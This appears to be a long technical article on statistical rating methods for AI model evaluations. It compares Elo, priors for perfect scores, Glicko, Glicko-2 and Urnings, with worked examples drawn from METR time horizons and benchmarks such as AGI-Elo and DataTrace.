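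The stationary distribution is centred slightly away from the true ability. If a model takes items of one fixed difficulty and passes more than half of them, its average predicted pass rate still converges to its real one. But the curve flattens towards the top, so a rating that is too high raises the prediction less than a rating that is too low by the same amount reduces it. The average prediction can therefore match the real pass rate only if the ratings centre slightly above the true ability. For a model that passes fewer than half of the items, they centre slightly below it.

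The bias is roughly (p − 0.5) × K/2 logits. For a model that passes 91% of its items at K = 0.4, the bias is 14 points, which is small compared with the 80 points of jitter. Cortez and Tossounian had to use a step size equivalent to about 350 points to make the bias easy to see in a graph.

Averaging the ratings over time cancels some of the jitter. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* studies this procedure, discarding the early ratings as a "burn-in" and averaging the rest. The paper proves that these averages, though not the latest ratings, converge about as fast as the best known methods if K is suitably small. The proof assumes that each match is drawn at random with fixed probabilities, and that all ratings are capped within a range of ±M logits, which real systems seldom do. The bound on the squared error contains the factor e^(4M), or about 160,000 for M = 3, so the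 theorem shows how the error scales but is too loose for calculating a margin of error.

Under the straight-line approximation with K = 0.4, averaging the ratings from the last 100 of 130 matched items gives a standard deviation of about 33 points, compared with 80 for the final rating alone and 30 for a batch fit to all 130 items. Averaging therefore recovers most of the precision lost by keeping K constant, although the small bias remains.

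### When models meet only items

In an item bank, every match is between a model and an item, so Cortez and Tossounian's assumption that any two players can meet doesn't hold. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* allows pairs that never meet, as long as some chain of matches connects everyone. Convergence can be very slow if few pairings link one part of the pool to another. In one of the paper's simulations, only one pair of players linked two groups of 20, and the ratings converged much faster when that pair played far more than its share of matches.

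Both papers also assume that one side gains exactly the points the other loses. This isn't true when the evaluator holds the item difficulties fixed, but fixing them helps because the model's ability is then the only unknown. Bolsinova and colleagues ran 500 simulations of this case, each with 1,000 learners, 1,000 answers per learner and 200 items fixed at their true difficulties. The ratings settled around stable values with a small bias, and doubling K roughly halved the time they took to settle.

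Evaluators break the assumption of random item selection more often than any other, because adaptive tests choose items based on the current rating. With fixed item difficulties, this caused only minor error. Every rating settled slightly too low when the system aimed for a 70% pass rate, and there was hardly any bias when it aimed for 50%. Aiming for 90% instead of 70% required about 50% more answers.

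When the system also updated the item difficulties, the ratings never settled. Their spread kept growing, although the true abilities and difficulties were constant. This happened because the system chooses items partly by the current errors in their ratings. Strong learners tend to receive items that are overrated at that moment, pass them more often than predicted and gain points. Hard items tend to go to overrated learners, who fail more often than predicted, so the items gain points too. *Tracking with (Un)Certainty* (Hofman, Brinkhuis and colleagues, 2020) shows similar growth in the real ratings of Math Garden's subtraction exercises between 2013 and 2017. The order of learners and items stayed intact, but comparing ratings from different years became unsafe. Fixing the item difficulties avoids this problem, which is a good reason not to let a new model's results change them while the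 test is still running.

Another assumption is that results follow a single scale of ability. *The impact of intransitivity on the Elo rating system* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2025) proves that when players don't fit on one scale, their ratings depend on who plays whom. For a given mix of opponents, there is still exactly one point at which the expected rating change is zero. A model that is good at coding and poor at biology can therefore have a stable rating that would be different if the item bank contained more biology.

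Finally, the theorems apply as the number of matches grows without limit, but a test has a limited number of items. If all 40 of CyBench's hacking exercises were well matched to a new model and K were 32, the final rating would still contain about 15% of the starting error, or 30 points if the model started 200 points off.

### Repeated runs and new items

An evaluator who runs out of items can run the model on the same ones again. A model's answers often vary between runs. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) notes that they can differ even when the prompt is identical and the model is set to choose the most likely next word every time. Under the Rasch model, the chance of a pass depends only on ability and difficulty, so if item difficulties were known exactly, a repeat would be as informative as a new item of equal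 difficulty.

In practice, though, a model usually gets the same result each time it attempts a particular task, even when its predicted chance of passing is near 50%. The evaluation organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take skilled people, and defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it is predicted to pass half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts the time horizon of GPT-5, a 2025 model, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third and had mixed results on the rest. The 50% therefore mostly reflects the evaluator's uncertainty about which tasks the model can do, and repeating a task whose outcome never changes doesn't reduce that uncertainty.

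The loss is easy to calculate. Suppose that the tasks with mixed results have a pass rate of exactly 50%, which is the assumption most favourable to repeats. The variance of a single result is 0.25. Two thirds of that, 0.167, comes from differences between tasks, and only the remaining 0.083 comes from variation between runs. With m tasks and r runs of each, the variance of the average pass rate is

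0.167/m + 0.083/(m × r)

METR launches six runs per task. Compared with a single run, this reduces the variance of the pass rate on m tasks from 0.25/m to 0.181/m, as much as having 1.4 times as many tasks would. Unlimited runs per task would be equivalent to only 1.5 times as many tasks. With a budget of 600 runs on tasks near the horizon, running 600 different tasks once each would give a standard error of 2.0 percentage points on the pass rate, compared with 4.2 for 100 tasks run six times each.

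An Elo update that treats each run as a new match does not account for this. If a model passes a matched item six times in a row at K = 32, its rating rises by 86 points, compared with 16 for a single pass, although the five extra passes may only show that this one task happens to suit the model. Similarly, a batch fit that counts six runs as six independent items gives a standard error about half the proper size. A simple precaution is to average each item's runs into a single result between 0 and 1 before updating, so that no item can move the rating by more than K.

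Repeated runs are still useful, partly because running a model five more times on an old task can cost far less than writing a new two-hour task and paying skilled professionals to attempt it. Repeats also separate the tasks a model can do reliably from those it manages only occasionally, which is impossible with a single run per task.

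## How the starting value biases a new model's first ratings

A strong new model may pass every item on a short test. Maximum likelihood then gives it an infinite rating, so any finite rating must depend partly on Elo's starting value or, in a batch fit, on the prior.

### Why a perfect record has no best-fitting rating

Suppose a model passes five items of difficulty 2, measured in logits. Under the Rasch model, the chance of passing all five is 3% for a model with an ability of 2, 53% at an ability of 4, 91% at 6 and 99% at 8. The chance keeps rising with ability, so no finite rating fits the results best. Each pass adds 1 − P to the slope of the log-likelihood, where P is the chance of passing that item, and only a fail would subtract from the slope. If a model fails every item, its estimate falls towards minus infinity.

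Wright (1986), in *Bayes' Answer to Perfection*, says that the sensible response to a perfect score is to "give harder items". School examiners often can't, so they have conventions for turning perfect scores into finite ratings. Wright (1998), in *Estimating Rasch Measures for Extreme Scores*, lists eight of them. The simplest subtracts half a point from a perfect score, so the model in the example is treated as having 4.5 passes out of five and gets a rating of 4.2. The manual for Winsteps, a Rasch analysis program, gives 0.3 points as the standard deduction on its page *EXTRSCORE= extreme score adjustment for extreme measures*. With that deduction, the model's rating is 4.8.

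Deducting a quarter of a point instead of half a point from a perfect score raises the rating by about 0.7 logits, or 120 Elo points, however long the test is, though Wright calls most of the difference between the eight methods "hair-splitting". He assumes that people only give tests they think suit the test-taker, so a perfect score means an ability only slightly above the test's range. That is reasonable for a school class, but much less so for a new AI model taking a benchmark written for models two generations older.

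### Five passes and a prior

A prior replaces these conventions with an explicit assumption. Suppose the evaluator's prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, roughly the spread of abilities among the models used to calibrate the items. The MAP estimate is the ability at which the upward push from the five passes equals the pull of the prior:

5 × (1 − P) = θ

For items of difficulty 2, the solution is θ = 2.2, where P is 0.56. The standard error is 1 / √(1 + 5P(1 − P)), or 0.67, which gives an approximate 95% interval of 0.9 to 3.5.

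If the model's true ability is 4, the interval does not include it. Five passes is the highest possible score on this test, so no result could produce an interval that includes 4. The model would have to pass ten such items in a row before the upper end reached 4.

Five straight passes are too few to outweigh the prior. They are about ten times as likely from a model with an ability of 4 as from one with an ability of 2.2, but under the prior, an ability of 2.2 is about 250 times as likely as one of 4.

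An Elo rating stays even closer to its starting value. If the rating starts at 0, five passes raise it to 1.6 logits with a step size of 0.4 logits, and to 0.8 logits with a step size of 32 Elo points.

Wright offers a convenient way to see how strong a prior is. A normal prior with standard deviation S, in logits, carries about as much information as an imaginary test of

N = 4 / S²

items, all with a difficulty equal to the prior's mean, of which the model passed half. A standard deviation of 1 is therefore worth four items. The 500-point prior that *OpenDeepThink* used for Codeforces ratings is worth half an item. The 78-point prior needed to match Elo in the three-item example is worth about 20 imaginary items, against three real ones.

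A prior worth N items still accounts for roughly N / (N + n) of the estimate after n real items close to the model's ability. If the prior has a standard deviation of 1 logit, N is about 4, so the prior's share after 40 items is 9%. A model whose ability is 4 logits above the prior's mean would get a rating about 60 points too low. This error is small compared with the other uncertainties in a 40-item test, but after only five items the prior would account for almost half of the estimate.

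The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. If the evaluator adds Wright's four imaginary items to the five real ones, the estimate rises from 2.2 to 2.6 and the interval becomes 1.0 to 4.3, which includes 4. A normal prior's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to the estimate's distance from the prior's mean, but two imaginary fails can never pull harder than two real ones. A prior with limited pull is safer when a model might be far from anything tested before.

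### Strong models rated too low, weak models too high

Shrinkage moves every estimate towards the centre of the prior. When the prior comes from past models, a new model that is much better or worse than they were gets a rating too close to theirs. In the reverse of the five-pass example, a model that fails five items of difficulty −2 gets an estimate of −2.2 even if its true ability is −4.

Statisticians accept this bias because shrinkage reduces the average error. If new models were random draws from the prior, shrunken estimates would have a smaller mean squared error than unshrunken ones, and 95% intervals would contain the true ability about 95% of the time. An evaluator who rates hundreds of small variants of existing models can reasonably rely on that.

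A developer's new flagship is not a random draw from the same population as the calibration sample, because evaluators test it expecting it to be better than its predecessors, and the sample usually includes many older and smaller models. Under the prior in the example, only about one model in 30,000 would have an ability above 4. If each generation is stronger than the last, the errors for new flagships all go in the same direction and don't average out.

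A prior on another parameter can push the rating the other way. METR fits two parameters to each model, the time horizon and a slope, which plays the role of discrimination. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that until 3 March 2026 the fit also mistakenly penalised the square of the slope. This penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on a slope of zero, so it made every fitted curve too flat. When a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve with the same overall pass rate crosses the 50% line at a longer task length. The penalty therefore made strong models' time horizons too long and tended to make weak models' too short. Removing it cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

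METR also tried pulling each model's slope towards the average slope of all the models. Predictions for tasks left out of the fit improved as the pull got stronger, and they were best when every model had the same slope. The penalty that pulled slopes towards zero did harm because zero was a bad guess, but information from earlier models can improve a new model's rating.

### Other errors in the first results

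The difficulty of the first items determines how long the starting value lasts. Take a model with a true ability of 4, the same normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and three possible sets of ten items:

| Difficulty of the first ten items | Most likely kind of result | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 10 passes | 1.1 |
| 4 | 5 passes | 2.8 |
| 7 | 0 passes | 0.0 |

All three estimates are too low, but the first and last are much further off, because almost any strong model would pass ten very easy items and almost any model would fail ten very hard ones. For a model weaker than the prior's mean, uninformative items leave the rating too high instead.

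These figures assume that the items' stated difficulties are correct. The rating will be too high if the first items are easier than stated or happen to suit the model, and too low if they are harder. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, shows how much one group of tasks can matter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of METR's tasks of one to two hours, yet its time horizon was only 59 minutes because it failed every task of two to four hours, which lowered the whole fitted curve. Failures on longer tasks are legitimate evidence of a limit unless those tasks were unusually hard for their length or unsuited to the model, which is difficult to rule out with so few tasks in that range.

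Leaked items make ratings too high. If a model has seen the answers to two of ten items that match its ability, it will pass about six instead of five, which adds about 70 points to a maximum-likelihood rating. More testing removes the influence of the starting value, but it doesn't remove this error if a fifth of the new items have leaked too.

METR checked for leaks by recalculating its results without the public tasks, which make up roughly 15% of the total. Most models' time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research engineering. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR notes that the model is generally good at such optimisation problems. The higher rating with these tasks included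 may therefore reflect real skill, but the check shows how much of it depended on a handful of tasks.

Early ratings are also biased upward when people look only at the highest one. Suppose five groups each test the same model on ten different items matched to its ability. Each group's maximum-likelihood rating has a standard error of about 110 points, and the highest of the five will be about 130 points too high on average. The average of all five would have a standard error of about 50 points and almost no bias. The same error occurs when a developer runs many benchmarks and publishes only the best results. Shrinkage lowers high estimates, which partly offsets this error, but an evaluator can't assume the two errors are the same size.

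### Wider priors and predecessors

The easiest improvement is to widen the prior. In the five-pass example, raising the prior's standard deviation from 1 to 2 moves the estimate from 2.2 to 3.5. With a standard deviation of 4, the estimate is 4.8 and the interval runs from 1.4 to 8.1, which better reflects what five passes can establish.

*Handling Extreme Scores in Vertically Scaled Fixed-Length Computerized Adaptive Tests* (2022) supports a prior of about this width. Using simulations and data from a school test that placed all grades on one scale, the study checked whether each method rated students with perfect scores higher than maximum likelihood rated students with one wrong answer. MAP estimates did so when the prior's standard deviation was 4 or more. The narrow prior in the five-pass example fails this check because it gives a perfect score a rating of only 2.2, while maximum likelihood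 gives a model with four passes out of five a rating of 3.4.

A wide prior reduces precision only slightly once a model has answered a few dozen suitable items. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates a new model's ability from 50 of 37,682 questions, choosing each one based on the earlier answers. Fifty well-matched items carry about twelve times as much weight as even a prior with a standard deviation of 1. With only five items, a wide prior leaves an interval that accurately reflects the uncertainty but may be too broad for the rating to be useful. Glicko, a later chess system that stores an uncertainty alongside each rating, also starts new players with a wide uncertainty.

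To get a narrower interval from the same few items, the evaluator needs more information, and one obvious source is the model's predecessor. Kandemir and colleagues did something similar on the French medical platform, starting Elo from estimates based on the previous year's data instead of from zero. This reduced errors considerably, especially in students' first interactions with the platform. They say a system starting from zero typically needs at least 100 attempts for reliable estimates, and that bad initial values can distort later updates for a long time, particularly for students and questions with few attempts.

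AI models improve from one release to the next, so an evaluator might start a new model's rating at its predecessor's rating plus the expected improvement. This starting value would have been too low for Claude Opus 4.6 and too high for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both released on 5 February 2026. Claude Opus 4.5, released about two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a time horizon of about five hours. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, puts growth at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently. At the slower rate, Opus 4.6 would have had a horizon of about 6 hours, and at the faster rate about 8, but METR's corrected estimate was about 12. According to akimakimov (2026), in *AGI Progress Journal*, METR first put GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5 hours, slightly below the 6.6 hours of GPT-5.2, so adding any expected improvement would have made the starting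 value too high.

Long-range forecasts can miss by more. In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a forecaster who had since joined METR reviews their own predictions from 14 January 2026. The long-run trend implied that the best time horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and the forecaster raised that to a median of 24. A month later, with Opus 4.6 already at about 12 hours, the forecaster considered the predictions "much too conservative". A prior based on a trend therefore needs to be wide enough to allow for a change in the trend as well as differences between models.

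### Background information about the test-taker

A predecessor's rating is only one fact about a new model, and education researchers have methods for using many such facts together. Park, Van den Noortgate and colleagues (2019), in *An explanatory item response theory method for alleviating the cold-start problem*, applied one to students joining an online learning system. In ordinary IRT, every new student has the same prior. In explanatory IRT, the centre of the prior depends on the student's characteristics:

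θ = γ₀ + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ε

Here x₁, x₂ and so on describe the student, for example by age or learning disability. The method estimates the weights γ from earlier students' characteristics and answers, and ε is the part of ability that the characteristics don't explain. A new student starts at the predicted ability instead of the overall average, and Elo updates the estimate from there. The method also predicts how much a student's ability has changed during a break from the system. It substantially reduced the errors in estimated ability in simulations under various conditions, and the researchers illustrated it with data from a popular learning platform.

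In *Integrating Machine Learning into Item Response Theory*, Pliakos, Joo and colleagues measured the benefit of background information on two real datasets. One covered 2,044 students who took a 20-item statistics exam, with 23 background variables such as hours of mathematics per week. The other covered 229 students on an online course with 145 items, of which the median student answered 13. For each dataset, they trained several prediction methods on 90% of the students and predicted the abilities of the rest from their background alone.

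| Starting value | Mean squared error, exam | Mean squared error, online course |
|---|---|---|
| Average of earlier students | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| Linear regression on background | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Random forest on background | 0.45 | 0.24 |

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, reduced the typical error from about 150 Elo points to about 115 on the exam and from about 100 to 85 on the online course. By Wright's formula, background information reduced the error in both cases by roughly as much as four extra well-matched items would have. This is approximate because the researchers had no direct measure of ability and compared their predictions with IRT estimates based on the students' answers.

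Using four fewer items helps when each item is a day-long task but makes little difference when the test has thousands of quick questions. For AI models, the background variables might be the developer, the training compute, the release date and the predecessor's rating. Evaluators have far fewer past models than the exam had students, so simple linear regression would probably work better than a random forest. An unusually strong model from a developer with a poor record would still start too low.

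The new model's own answers can also supply background information. *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses* (2026) compares a model's answers to a few questions with the stored answers of earlier models to predict its score on a whole benchmark. Adding an IRT ability estimate to this comparison gave the best or nearly the best predictions in 14 of 16 settings. The tests left out the new model's entire family, so the method could not copy a close relative's score. IRT alone did much worse than the other methods on WMT-14, a translation benchmark, which suggests that similarity between answers can capture information that a single ability estimate leaves out.

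### Predicting time horizons from other benchmarks

A new model often has published scores on several benchmarks before anyone runs a particular test on it. In February 2026, one forecaster used such scores to predict METR's time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. The forecaster first fitted an IRT model to ten benchmarks of agentic tasks or difficult reasoning, treating each benchmark much like an item with its own difficulty and discrimination. The forecaster then converted ability into a time horizon, using a regression on eight 2025 models that METR had already measured.

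The prediction for GPT-5.3-Codex was close to the 8.7 hours that the forecaster's followers expected on average. The prediction for Opus 4.6 was far above the 7.9 hours they expected, mostly because of one very high score on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract puzzles that had the highest fitted difficulty of the ten. The forecaster suspected that both developers had published only flattering results, and therefore settled on personal estimates of about 8.7 hours for Opus and 8.25 for Codex.

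Google then released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a long list of scores, including an exceptionally high one on ARC-AGI-2. When the forecaster added these scores and refitted the statistical model, the estimated difficulty of ARC-AGI-2 fell and that of SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose. Opus 4.6 now got much less credit for its ARC-AGI-2 score, and GPT-5.3-Codex moved slightly ahead of it, although neither had taken a new test. So few models had reported results on the newest benchmarks that one company's release changed the predicted order of two other companies' models.

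METR added both models to its results on 20 February. The first figures, as akimakimov recorded them, were 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 and 6.5 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex, so the refitted model had ranked the two in the wrong order. The forecaster's earlier personal estimates ranked them correctly but were far too close together. The Codex estimate was 27% too high, and the Opus estimate was 40% too low, or 27% too low against the corrected figure.

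The test covered only two models, and METR's intervals often extend by a factor of two in both directions, so errors of this size don't discredit the method. They suggest that other benchmarks can give a starting value good enough for choosing the first tasks, but that the prior around it should be wide. An evaluator should also refit the prediction whenever a new model's scores arrive, since those scores can change the estimated difficulty of the benchmarks.

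### The circularity objection

Evaluators often use a new model's rating to find out whether AI progress has sped up or slowed down. Starting the rating at the predecessor's level plus the usual improvement builds in the assumption that the pace has not changed.

Suppose the trend predicts an improvement of 1 logit and the evaluator sets the prior's standard deviation at 0.5 logits, which gives the prior as much weight as 16 items matched to the model's ability. If the new model is no better than its predecessor, its estimated improvement after 16 such items will be about 0.5 logits. If it has improved by 2 logits, the estimate will be about 1.5. In both cases the rating is too close to the trend, and an evaluator who adds it to the record and extends the trend from there carries part of the error into the next model's starting value.

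Past results may not show which trend to use. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyses METR's results with a 2PL model and reaches the conclusion in its title. If several growth curves fit the data about equally well, choosing one as the prior adds an assumption the data don't support.

METR avoids the problem by fitting each model's time horizon separately, without using data from earlier models or the trend. This suits a study of progress, but each estimate then depends on the few tasks near that model's limit. An evaluator who needs a usable rating from only a handful of results can report it under several priors. The first column of estimates below is for the original five passes on items of difficulty 2. The second is for a longer test, in which the model passes 25 of 50 items of difficulty 4.

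| Prior | After 5 passes | After 50 items |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 2.2 | 3.7 |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 4 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Predecessor plus trend: mean 3, standard deviation 1 | 3.7 | 3.9 |

After five passes, the estimates differ by 2.6 logits, or about 450 Elo points, so the rating depends largely on the choice of prior. After 50 well-chosen items, they differ by about 50 points. The evaluator can then publish one number with little dispute over the prior, or keep testing if a 50-point difference could change a decision about the model's safety.

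Agreement between priors is reassuring only if they rest on different assumptions. Three trend-based priors that all assume threefold annual growth will agree even if growth has risen to tenfold. At least one prior should therefore be wide and not based on the trend. The evaluator should choose all the priors before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick the one that gives the most convenient rating.

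## Ratings that track their own uncertainty

A constant K gives a new model's fifth result the same weight as its five-hundredth. Early results should move the rating a lot and later ones very little. Several rating systems therefore shrink the step size as results come in, and some also report how uncertain the rating still is.

### Step sizes that fall with each result

The simplest method in Pelanek's survey replaces K with a function of the number of results so far:

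U(n) = a / (1 + b × n)

Here n is the number of items the model has already taken, a is the size of the first step, and b controls how fast the steps shrink. Developers of a system for practising geography facts fitted a = 1 and b = 0.05 to their data, with ratings in logits. With these values, the first result can move a rating by up to 174 Elo points, the 21st by 87 and the 101st by 29.

For items matched to the model's ability, the straight-line approximation used earlier for a constant K gives this comparison:

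| Items taken | Starting error left, K = 0.4 | Starting error left, falling step | Random error, K = 0.4 | Random error, falling step | Random error, batch fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 10% | 75 points | 111 points | 110 points |
| 30 | 4% | 1% | 80 | 84 | 63 |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 80 | 54 | 35 |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 80 | 25 | 16 |

The falling step removes the influence of the starting value much sooner, and the rating keeps getting more precise. It still does worse than a batch fit because the steps shrink too slowly for a model whose ability is fixed. When the number of items n is large, the step is about 20/n logits, while the ideal for matched items is 4/n. An evaluator should therefore not copy step-size parameters fitted to students.

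Math Garden, the arithmetic system, used a different rule. A pupil's uncertainty starts at 1, falls by 1/40 with each answer and rises by 1/30 for each day since the previous attempt. Forty answers in one sitting reduce it from 1 to 0, and 30 days without an attempt return it to 1. The rule suits pupils, who learn and forget between sessions, but not a model with fixed weights.

These rules shrink the step based on the number of answers, regardless of how informative each one was. A hundred passes on very easy items shrink it as much as a hundred results on well-matched items. If a strong model happens to get the easy items first, its rating can hardly move by the time it reaches the informative ones.

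### Glicko

Glickman (2000) writes in *The Glicko-2 System for Rating Players in Head-to-Head Competition* that Elo's "fundamental weakness" is treating all ratings as equally precise. Glickman's earlier system, Glicko, gives each player a rating R and a rating deviation σ, which is the standard error of the rating. New players usually start at 1500 with a deviation of 350.

Suppose a model with rating R and deviation σ takes an item with rating D and deviation s. Glicko first computes a discount for the uncertainty about the item:

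g = 1 / √(1 + 3q²s² / π²), where q = ln 10 / 400

If the item's difficulty is known exactly, s is 0 and g is 1. If the item is as uncertain as a new player, g is 0.67. The discount pulls the predicted chance of a pass towards 50%:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(R − D) / 400))

A model rated 400 points above an item has a 91% chance of passing if g is 1, and an 82% chance if g is 0.67. With y for the result, the updates are

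new σ = 1 / √(1/σ² + q²g²P(1 − P))

new R = R + q × (new σ)² × g × (y − P)

The second formula is the Elo update with a step size that depends on the deviation. A constant K of 32 equals the step size Glicko would use for a model whose deviation after the update was about 75 points.

If a new model rated 1500 with a deviation of 350 passes an item known to have a difficulty of 1500, g is 1 and P is 0.5. The result adds 0.00000828 to the model's initial 1/σ² of 0.00000816, roughly doubling it, and the deviation falls to 247. The rating rises by 0.00576 × 247² × 0.5, or 175 points. A fail would have lowered the rating by 175 points, and the deviation would also have fallen to 247. If the item had also been new, with a deviation of 350, the pass would have raised the model's rating by 162 points and reduced its deviation only to 290.

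In the earlier three-item example, Glicko moves the rating from 1500 to 1675, then 1567, then 1663, with a final deviation of 174. The MAP estimate with the same starting distribution is 1666. Elo with K = 32 ends at 1528.

Glicko also increases a player's rating deviation between competitions, up to the initial value of 350. The evaluator can switch this off for a model with fixed weights.

### A long run of passes

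Glicko approximates the batch fit that includes a prior. After each update, it replaces the true distribution of ability with a bell curve, and it uses the rating from before the update to calculate how informative a result was. This causes little error when the rating is roughly right, but a lot when a strong model enters far below its true level and passes everything.

Chess organisers often process all of a player's recent games together, as one rating period, by adding up the terms for the separate games. An evaluator who has a full set of test results might do the same. For a new model that starts at 1500 with a deviation of 350 and passes only items of difficulty 1500, the ratings and their standard errors are about as follows:

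| Passes in a row | Glicko, one result at a time | Glicko, one rating period | MAP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1902 ± 137 | 1816 ± 105 | 1962 ± 188 |
| 100 | 2120 ± 76 | 1844 ± 35 | 2280 ± 150 |

After 100 passes in one rating period, the upper end of Glicko's 95% interval is about 1910, which is 370 points below the MAP estimate. The formula treats each item as evenly matched with the model, even though a model that passes 100 in a row is clearly stronger than the items. Processing the results one at a time is better, but it still halves the standard error.

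An evaluator rating one model on items of known difficulty can avoid the approximation by listing possible abilities every ten points, multiplying the prior by the likelihood at each, and rescaling the products to add up to one. Pelanek describes a version of this method for student systems. The method takes more time and memory than Glicko but still works when the curve has a guessing floor, which would make Glicko's formulas much harder to derive.

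Pelanek also reports that principled treatments of uncertainty have brought no significant advantage in modelling students, and that a simple decreasing step size may be enough. That is plausible for practice systems, but a safety evaluator may have to decide whether a model could be above some threshold, and then the width of the rating's interval can matter as much as its centre.

### Glicko-2

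Glicko's deviation shrinks by the same amount whether a result is expected or surprising. Glicko-2 adds a third number, the volatility, which rises when results keep differing from what the rating predicts. Higher volatility widens the deviation, so the next results move the rating further. When results become consistent again, the deviation shrinks. Glickman designed this for players whose skill suddenly improves.

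The skill of a model with frozen weights can't suddenly improve. If its results keep surprising the evaluator, its starting rating may have been far off, some item difficulties may be wrong, or the model may be strong in one subject and weak in another. Larger rating updates fix only the first problem. In the other two cases, rising volatility is a useful warning, but the evaluator has to inspect the items to find the cause.

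### AGI-Elo: Glicko for models and test cases

In *AGI-Elo*, Sun and colleagues rated models and test cases together using the original Glicko formulas. Every model and test case started at 1500 with a deviation of 350, and each match changed both ratings. The smallest dataset was LiveCodeBench, with 880 problems, and the largest was the image collection ImageNet, with 50,000 pictures. Each was used to rate 20 models, which gave ImageNet a million matches. The researchers shuffled the order of the matches and allowed scores between 0 and 1 for tasks without a simple pass or fail, such as predicting the paths of cars.

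The update formula printed in the paper omits the factor q² before g²P(1 − P). Without it, the first pass in the worked example would add 0.01 points and cut the deviation from 350 to 2, and no rating would ever move a full point from 1500. The published ratings go up to 2446, so the omission is presumably a misprint.

On ImageNet, the ratings of image classifiers rose from 1586 for AlexNet, from 2012, to 2035 for ConvNeXt-Large, from 2022. AlexNet had at least an even chance of classifying 64% of the pictures correctly, and ConvNeXt-Large had the same for about 85%.

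Because every model took every test case, the ratings ranked the models almost exactly as plain average scores did, with rank correlations of at least 0.998 on all six datasets. The ratings' main advantage over an average is that they predict scores on cases of a given difficulty. The average prediction error ranged from 1.7 percentage points on COCO, an object-detection dataset, to 6.6 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. MMLU questions have four options, but the curve has no minimum score for guessing, which may explain part of the larger error. The researchers tested the predictions on the same results they had used to set the ratings, so the errors measure how well the curve fits those results, not how well it would predict a new model's.

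Sun and colleagues mainly wanted to know how far the best models were from mastering each task. They measured this as the rating gap between the best model and the hardest test case, and found gaps of 233 to 387 points. A model that closed this gap would have an even chance of passing the hardest case. For a 99% chance, the gap is 1,031 to 1,185 points, but 798 of those are the same for every task, because the formula always requires a rating 798 points above a case's for a 99% pass rate.

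These gaps depend heavily on one test case per dataset, and each case had at most 20 opponents. Under Glicko's formulas, a test case's deviation is at least 76 points after 20 results and at least 123 after seven. If no model passed the hardest case, its rating is finite only because of the starting distribution, as is the rating of a model with a perfect record.

The driving dataset NAVSIM had seven participants, including a human driver. In slides for a talk on the project, Sun and colleagues rated the human at 2252, the best AI system at 2041 and the hardest case at 2273. The 21-point gap between the human and the hardest case is far smaller than the uncertainty in that case's rating, so it cannot show whether human drivers have mastered the task. The 211-point gap between the human and the AI system is better supported, because both faced the same 12,147 cases and errors in the difficulty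 ratings of individual cases largely average out.

### DataTrace: one large update

*DataTrace* (Kwok, Lin and Luo, 2027), a benchmark of database faults, uses Glicko-2 to rate the AI agents that look for them. An agent might learn that a dashboard shows revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million, and have to trace the error to its source, such as a table of outdated exchange rates. It wins only if it names the right source and has inspected at least half of the evidence that leads there, so a correct guess made without looking counts as a loss.

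Every agent starts with a rating of 1500 and attempts the same fixed set of 64 tasks twice. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 1588, and the open model Qwen3-30B came last with 1005.

All 17 published ratings match, to the nearest point, a single Glicko update that treats the 128 results as one rating period against one opponent rated 1500 with a deviation of 350. Each extra win therefore adds 8 points, however hard the task, and the ranking is the same as one by number of wins.

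The single update also pulls ratings towards 1500, as in the example of the 100 passes. Qwen3-30B won 2 of its 128 attempts, or 1.6%, but its rating of 1005 implies about a 13% chance of winning against that opponent under Glicko's formula. A maximum-likelihood fit with the opponent fixed at 1500 would rate it near 780. An agent that won all 128 attempts would get 2011, and one that won all of 1,280 attempts would get only 2018. This does little harm while the best agents win about half the time, but it would badly underrate a future agent that nearly always won.

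The benchmark also has a mode in which a second AI system generates new faults aimed at the agent's weaknesses, and both systems get ratings. GPT-5 finished ahead of its generator, 1530 to 1470, while GPT-4o mini finished behind, 1308 to 1692. A rating of 1500 in this mode means only that an agent is evenly matched with its own generator, so two agents rated 1500 may have faced faults of quite different difficulty.

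### Urnings

Glicko needs an assumption about how ability changes over time, and its rating deviation only approximates the uncertainty in a rating. *Urnings* (Bolsinova, Maris and colleagues, 2021) proposes a rating system that needs no such assumption and has a known standard error whenever ability stays constant for long enough.

In this system, a rating is an urn of n balls, some green and some red. The share of green balls, π, stands for an ability of ln(π / (1 − π)) logits, so a half-green urn means an ability of 0. The Rasch formula is equivalent to a game in which a model and an item each draw a ball from their own urn, and both draw again until the colours differ. The model passes the item if its ball is the green one.

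After each real result, the algorithm plays this game once with the current urns and compares the two outcomes:

new green balls = old green balls + real result − simulated result

If the model passed and the simulated model failed, a green ball replaces a red one in the model's urn. If the model failed and the simulated model passed, a red ball replaces a green one. If the results agree, the urn stays the same. Elo doesn't simulate a result, and instead subtracts the expected result, P, from the actual one.

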